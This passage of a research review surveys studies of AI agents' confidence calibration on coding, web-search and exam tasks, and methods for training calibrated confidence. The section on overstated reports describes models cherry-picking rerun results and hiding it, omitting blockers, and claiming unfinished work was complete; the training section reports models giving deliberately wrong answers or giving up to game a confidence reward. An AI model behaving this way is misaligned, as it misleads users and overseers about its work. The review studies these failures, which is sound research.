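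*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks and newer models. The study drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes 107 lines of code in four files. One agent did the work, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work began, the second agent could read the project and the task. During the work it saw what the first agent had done so far, and afterwards it saw the finished changes (the patch). It could not run code at any stage.

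| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean confidence before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |

In estimates made after the work, the models were overconfident by 34 to 55 percentage points. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

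The estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study fell as the work went on, whereas those Barkan and colleagues collected from the Sonnet models rose. Claude Opus 4.5 became underconfident by ten points before its confidence jumped again for the finished patch. The two studies may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to review the unfinished work and told it to consider signs of confusion. The decline was mostly useless as a warning, since confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones.

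Discrimination was poor at every stage. The table shows AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues give them.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| Halfway | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After, looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

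All three models estimated their chances of success slightly better before the work than after it, though they had less information beforehand. The intervals are far too wide to establish this difference, because 100 tasks gave only 22 to 35 successes per model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

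A model might also overrate its own work. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT solved more of the tasks overall, so both models may have rated its patches higher because they were better.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Kaddour and colleagues also told the second agent to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving its estimate. Mean confidence fell to about 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

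Any prompt that lowers confidence will improve calibration when most attempts fail, so it matters whether confidence fell more on failed patches than on working ones. For GPT, it fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on working ones, so the prompt had about the same effect as subtracting a constant. For Gemini, it fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on working ones, and for Claude by 16 and 8. This suggests the prompt helped Gemini and Claude find real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

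Some of the faults were real. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue show a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the identifier through the rest of the program, found that another function would drop it, and gave the change a 25% chance. The extra checking more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

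Even with the bug-finding prompt, a user would still get many bad patches. Under the ordinary prompt, 72% of failed patches received at least 70% confidence. Across the three models, 84 of 300 attempts succeeded. Even if all 84 working patches had received at least 70% confidence, only about 35% of the patches rated that highly would have worked. With the bug-finding prompt, at most about 46% would have worked.

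Asking several models for a second opinion would not have helped much either. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether an attempt would pass or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those predictions were right.

Kaddour and colleagues report that a statistical correction worked far better for GPT than the prompt did. Platt scaling, which converts each estimate using an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01. But they describe no separate set of tasks for testing the curve, so they probably fitted and tested it on the same 100 tasks. An ECE of 0.01 also looks too low for new tasks, because even someone who gave GPT's true success rate every time would typically show an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks by chance.

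The correction also doesn't change the order of the estimates, so AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the estimates barely separate successful repairs from failed ones, most would be close to 35% after correction, which would hardly help a manager decide which repairs to check.

### How small errors add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If all n steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. Suppose an agent succeeds at 98% of steps but believes it succeeds at 99%. On a quiz about single steps, this agent would look almost perfectly calibrated.

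| Steps | Agent's estimate for the whole task | True chance | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 points |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 24 points |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 points |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 12 points |

An error of one percentage point per step becomes 24 points over 50 steps. The gap shrinks on very long tasks because the agent's own estimate also becomes low. This only partly explains the overconfidence in the experiments. An agent that multiplied its chances of success at each step would expect to fail most very long tasks, but the real agents kept giving high estimates for work that usually failed.

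Fixing mistakes along the way changes these figures a lot. If the same agent catches and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.4% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 82%. If it catches 40%, the chance is 55%. An accurate forecast therefore depends on how often the agent will catch its own errors, which a quiz doesn't measure if the model answers each question only once.

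### When confidence becomes informative

Agents that search the web often recover from false starts, so their early confidence is a poor guide to whether they will succeed. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions from BrowseComp (which requires persistent searching for obscure facts), a Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam. They could make up to 80 tool calls and gave their confidence at every step.

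Confidence had an average AUROC of no more than 0.60 halfway through the longer runs, compared with 0.85 at the end. None of the other signals tested, such as the probabilities the models gave to their own words, did better early on, and combining several signals did not help.

The researchers' explanation is that agents keep changing direction. In one example, an agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and was 70% confident in that approach. It soon abandoned that search to try the Nobel clue, and found the right man only after combining the two clues. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs had at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5.

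If this explanation is right, confidence should become more informative after the last change, and it did. Its correlation with success was below 0.15 before that point and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points lower than that average when it was wrong.

An agent can easily change direction in a web search, but in coding it has to work with the files it has already altered. Li and colleagues therefore expected early confidence to be more useful in coding. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end for three of the models. These models also changed direction less often than in web search.

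The web-search agents' final confidence was informative but far too high. It averaged 65%, down from 77% halfway through, while only about 31% of attempts succeeded. It can still help decide when to try again. Restarting runs that ended with less than 90% confidence led to more correct answers than having the agents pause to rethink partway through, for a similar number of steps.

An agent can have a high AUROC without being able to tell how a particular attempt is going. Suppose it succeeds on nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task. If it gives 90% confidence to every easy attempt and 10% to every hard one, its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. But its confidence is the same for every attempt at a given task, so it does not separate successful attempts from failed ones within either task.

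In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) studied recorded runs from three simulated environments. A small untrained agent's confidence predicted success little better than chance overall, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.58. Even after training, the agent was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task than at recognizing which tasks it would fail. A predictor based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86. An agent's confidence may therefore appear to detect failure when it is only falling as the run gets longer.

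### Whether the tasks were just hard

The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study solved at most 35% of their tasks, and almost any judge is overconfident on tasks that hard. A fair comparison needs quiz questions that models find about as difficult. Zhai and colleagues come close to this by testing models from the same three families on the original text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

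| | Exam questions correct | Exam calibration error | Coding tasks solved | ECE on coding tasks, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version for coding) | 33% | 45 points | 35% | 42 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 56 points | 22% | 66 points |
| Claude Opus (4.6 for the exam, 4.5 for coding) | 39% | 40 points | 27% | 37 points |

GPT-5.2 had about the same success rate on the coding tasks as on the exam and was about equally miscalibrated. Claude did much worse on the coding tasks, but its calibration error was no larger. Long coding tasks therefore don't seem to make these models more overconfident than a very hard exam does. The comparison is rough, because the exam used filtered questions and a different measure of calibration. Still, the exam results would have given a roughly correct estimate of the agents' overconfidence, whereas an easy quiz would have given a badly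 wrong one.

The three models also rank in the same order on the quiz and the agentic tasks, with Claude best and Gemini worst. This is the clearest sign so far that a ranking can carry over from one to the other, though three models could easily fall into the same order by chance.

Difficulty explains the agents' poor discrimination less well than it explains their overconfidence. Suppose an agent succeeds half as often, but the distribution of its confidence stays the same among its successes and among its failures. Its overconfidence score rises, but its AUROC doesn't change. Difficulty could still reduce discrimination indirectly, because tasks that are all very hard may leave less variation for an agent to detect.

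Li and colleagues' agents answered 34% of the exam questions and 32% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, though the exam questions took 14 steps on average and the BrowseComp questions took 32. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC of final confidence was 0.79 on the exam and 0.89 on BrowseComp. Since confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on the longer task, neither length nor a low success rate can fully explain the AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 on finished patches.

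A more likely reason is that some results are easier to check than others. Once an agent has found a possible headmaster, it can check him against each clue. A patch can look right and still fail, and the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study couldn't run the patches. The Terminal-Bench agents, which could run commands and see what happened, did much better. But these studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is tentative.

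Barkan and colleagues found a smaller difference between quizzes and coding. They note that their AUROCs were similar to those Trent Cash and colleagues found when models judged themselves on trivia and on interpreting drawings. A model's ability to recognize a hard task may therefore carry over fairly well from quizzes, even when its ability to judge finished work does not.

### Overstated reports of finished work

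None of these studies asked a GPT-6 or Claude Fable model for its chance of success, and Kaddour and colleagues' tasks took at most about 15 minutes. The evidence on newer models and longer tasks comes mainly from the reports agents write when they finish. These reports seldom include a probability, so nobody can score their calibration, but users often take "done" to mean the agent is almost certain it succeeded.

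Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment by the research organization Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Sol achieved 15% of that paper's improvement and Fable 5 achieved none, but both wrote reports that implied success.

When their methods did not work, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and used the highest-scoring results. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Both models recognized in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

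These agents had evidence against their results and left it out of their reports. An overconfident agent, by contrast, believes that its work is better than it is. A user who reads such a report as the model's honest confidence may mistake poor reporting for poor self-knowledge. Better calibration alone would also not make the reports reliable.

OpenAI has found a similar problem in its own models, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses as "blocker deception". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which would be hard to explain unless the models often had the information and left it out.

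Other omissions may occur because the agent doesn't know its work is incomplete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to review a set of files. In 68% of runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though looking at a single line counted as looking at the whole file. When agents delegated work and the review was incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. An agent that delegates may not know which files the other agents skipped. Training may also have rewarded work that merely looked complete, but the researchers did not test this.

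Agents can also do a task well but misjudge what the user needed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims that agents made about their work, 235 of which (69%) overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's request was still unfinished. The tests gave the agent good reason to be confident, but they didn't check where it had uploaded the work.

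Asking an agent to check again does not always help. In one session in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to re-verify a feature item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were complete and that the feature worked. The developer then tried it and immediately got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' final reports with records of what they did. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program without ever running the final version. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records, though with so few reports the true rate of such conflicts could be as high as about 13%. This is a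 reason to check reports of success first when time is limited.

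## Whether confidence trained in one setting can be used in another

Marking an agent's long tasks is far slower and more expensive than marking trivia answers, so developers would like to train a model to give accurate confidence on short questions and then rely on its confidence in longer work. In people, quiz training has only partly helped with other kinds of judgment. Researchers have now tried similar training on language models and built other methods specifically for agents.

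Most models are overconfident before calibration training, so almost any training that lowers their confidence will reduce expected calibration error (ECE). Lowering confidence uniformly cannot raise AUROC, so a rise in AUROC is better evidence that training has made a model's confidence distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes attempts like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and overconfidence isn't penalized.

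Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

As in the Brier score, the outcome is 1 or 0. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
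| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

For any given answer, the model's expected reward is highest when it states the true chance that the answer is right. If that chance is p, the expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues proved that the model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance accurately.

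Whether an honest attempt earns more than a deliberately wrong answer depends on the size of the penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that if the penalty is doubled, the best expected reward for an honest attempt is p − 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is between 0 and 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect −0.12 for an honest attempt, but it can get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

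Some models learned to do this. On questions about sets of paragraphs, where essential paragraphs were sometimes missing, the doubled penalty cut a small model's accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on another. With the original penalty, accuracy mostly stayed close to that of a model rewarded only for right answers.

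### What carried over to new questions

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on six other question sets, including trivia, maths and graduate-level science.

| Model | ECE, training task | ECE, other sets | AUROC, training task | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
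| Rewarded only for right answers | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model trained to judge its answers | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Rewarded for accurate confidence too | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The model's improved ability to recognize its mistakes (discrimination) carried over almost completely to the new questions, but its calibration did not, with an ECE seven times as high as on the training task. Discrimination carried over less well when the researchers trained on maths instead, with an AUROC of 0.67 on maths and 0.60 on other subjects.

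The trained model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. The analysis helped a little, because the model's ECE on the other sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26 when it skipped this step. But the ECE of the model rewarded only for right answers fell only from 0.46 to 0.39 when it wrote the same analysis, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's reward.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Mark Steyvers, Catarina Belem and Padhraic Smyth asked a model each question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. They then worked out how often answers with a given level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. In a second kind of training, the model had to pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

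They trained GPT-4.1 mini on academic questions, school maths and trivia, then tested its stated confidence on three new subjects.

| New subject | AUROC: untrained → trained to rate → trained to rate and compare | ECE: untrained → trained to rate → trained to rate and compare |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.71 → 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.23 → 0.18 → 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 → 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.20 → 0.15 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 → 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.10 → 0.18 → 0.13 |

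Discrimination again improved on every new subject. Calibration got worse on common misconceptions, where the untrained model had been fairly well calibrated.

Training the model only to compare questions did not improve its ratings, and training it only to rate answers did not improve its comparisons. This is surprising, because a model with one internal estimate of its chances could use that estimate for both. The researchers concluded that the model learns the two as separate skills. Predicting success on a long task is a third kind of judgment, so training on quiz ratings may not improve it either.

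The researchers also trained a version of the model to report the agreement among its answers without converting it to a success rate. On average, this version's ECE was 0.27 higher, but its AUROC was about the same. The improved discrimination therefore came from learning to predict agreement, and the conversion only changed the value reported for each level of confidence.

Neither method needs marked answers from the new subject, except to check whether calibration has carried over.

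### Search engines and code interpreters

An agent's tools can also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a 3-billion-parameter model answering from memory, the same model with a tool, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool. They looked only at questions all three got wrong, so ideal confidence would have been low throughout.

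| Questions | Tool | Mean confidence when wrong: no tool | Tool, no training | Tool, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the passages tend to share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The model may then trust its answer more because it has searched.

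This fits the coding results from Kaddour and colleagues, where reviewers who could not run the patches gave high confidence to most of the failed ones. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the question type, because the model used search only for facts and code only for maths. The model's confidence on the maths questions also started at 97%, so it had little room to rise. Even the code users were nearly 90% confident when they were wrong.

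To reduce overconfidence in search agents, Xuan and colleagues first tried the reward that Damani and colleagues had proposed. They then designed one that always pays more for a right answer than for a wrong one. With both of its adjustable weights set to 1, it is:

reward if right = 2 − (1 − confidence)²

reward if wrong = −confidence²

A right answer earns between 1 and 2, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. The model still does best by stating its true chance p of being right, which gives an expected reward of p + p².

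They trained the agents on two sets of factual questions with a stored copy of Wikipedia, then tested them on SimpleQA Verified, which was not in the training. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search training | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| Original Brier reward | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Brier reward with a third of the penalty | 40.5% | 0.177 | 0.798 |
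| New reward | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |

The original Brier reward produced the best calibration and discrimination (AUROC) but lowered accuracy by 16 points. An agent can score very well on both measures by giving up on hard questions and reporting 0% confidence, since those failures are easy to recognize. A higher AUROC is therefore good evidence of better self-knowledge only if accuracy has not fallen.

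Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. But according to Tan and colleagues' analysis, a deliberate mistake never scores higher than an honest attempt under the original reward. A more likely problem is that trying adds very little to the score. If effort raises the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10%, the expected score rises by 0.0075 under the original reward and by 0.0575 under the new one.

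The new reward raised AUROC by about 0.06 in all three models tested, with accuracy about the same or slightly better. The agents had therefore learned to separate their right answers from their wrong ones more reliably, not only to lower their confidence. They were also better calibrated than ordinary search agents when the researchers replaced the stored Wikipedia with live web search without retraining the agents.

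The researchers trained a separate agent with the new reward for maths with a code interpreter, so this experiment tests whether the method works there rather than whether trained confidence carries over. On MATH-500, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057, but AUROC rose only from 0.622 to 0.636, so most of the improvement probably came from lower confidence. On the harder AIME problems, ECE was still above 0.5.

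### Predicting success from the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a separate predictor on records of finished runs instead of training the agent. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses 48 numbers to summarize the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. These numbers describe how the probabilities changed from step to step, how steady they were within each step, their values at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. The predictor multiplies each number by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability of success.

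The most informative single feature usually came from the first or last step, but overall the predictor used changes between steps more often than any other kind of feature. On graduate-level science questions, it relied mainly on the beginning and end of the run, while on simple factual questions it used a wider mix.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the predictor's ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence. But AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so the predictor had mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeds. Discrimination improved more on graduate-level science, where AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706.

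Zhang and colleagues also tested predictors on tasks not used to train them. The last row shows a general predictor trained on seven question sets and tested on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and tool use.

| Training runs → test runs | ECE | ECE if trained on the test task | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts → linked facts | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
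| Simple facts → graduate-level science | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| Academic multiple choice → Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven question sets → GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

The difference between calibration and discrimination is clearest in the third row. The predictor trained on multiple-choice questions ranked the exam runs as well as one trained on the exam itself, but its probabilities were off by about 50 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to different patterns of reasoning, but that should have made the ranking worse too. A simpler explanation is that the predictor's probabilities still reflected the higher success rate on the easier questions it was trained on. If so, lowering all its scores by the same amount would remove most of the error.

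Such a correction needs few marked runs. If an agent succeeds at 10% of its tasks, 50 marked runs will typically give an estimate within about four percentage points of the true rate. Training a new predictor needs more. Zhang and colleagues compared training sets of 100 to 400 marked runs on simple factual questions.

On GAIA, the general predictor had a lower ECE than one trained on GAIA, without needing any marked GAIA runs. But it was worse at telling successes from failures. Its Brier score was 0.245, worse than the GAIA-trained predictor's 0.233 and hardly better than the 0.25 of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues call the general version a potential "universal reliability layer", but a user could not rely on it to pick out the failed runs.

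The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which not every company provides. Because it uses the completed run, it can help someone decide which work to check, but not which tasks to assign.

### Training confidence on final outcomes

An agent deciding whether to continue or ask for help needs an estimate of how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. Hathidara therefore trained a small agent's confidence directly on final outcomes. The agent tried each task six times and stated its confidence at every step. If an attempt succeeded, every step counted as a success. The confidence reward was 1 minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The training also rewarded success at the task.

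In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text, Hathidara tested four versions of this reward.

| | Untrained agent | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19% to 20% |
| Mean confidence | 48% | 8% to 16% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |

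Hathidara points out that much of the improvement in calibration came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran longer. An agent that always gave 5.7% as its confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, as good as the worst trained agent's.

The gain in AUROC over the first three steps is better evidence of learning. An agent rewarded only for success and for stating its confidence in the right format gained just 0.019, which could be chance. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% afterwards.

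Nearly all of this gain came from recognizing earlier which tasks were likely to fail, not from distinguishing between attempts at the same task. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. But training did not help much in choosing which tasks to attempt. When the agent attempted only the half of tasks it was most confident about, it succeeded about 35% of the time, compared with 36% before training.

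The method needs many attempts in the target environment. Training used 2,880 attempts (120 rounds of 24), which the environment marked automatically. A company would find it much harder to collect that many outcomes for day-long projects.

Hathidara repeated the training in a second text game, TextWorld. The agent got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones early on, but a control experiment did not show that the confidence reward was the cause. Hathidara trained the agent again for this game, so nobody yet knows how well the confidence it learned in the household game would have worked in TextWorld.
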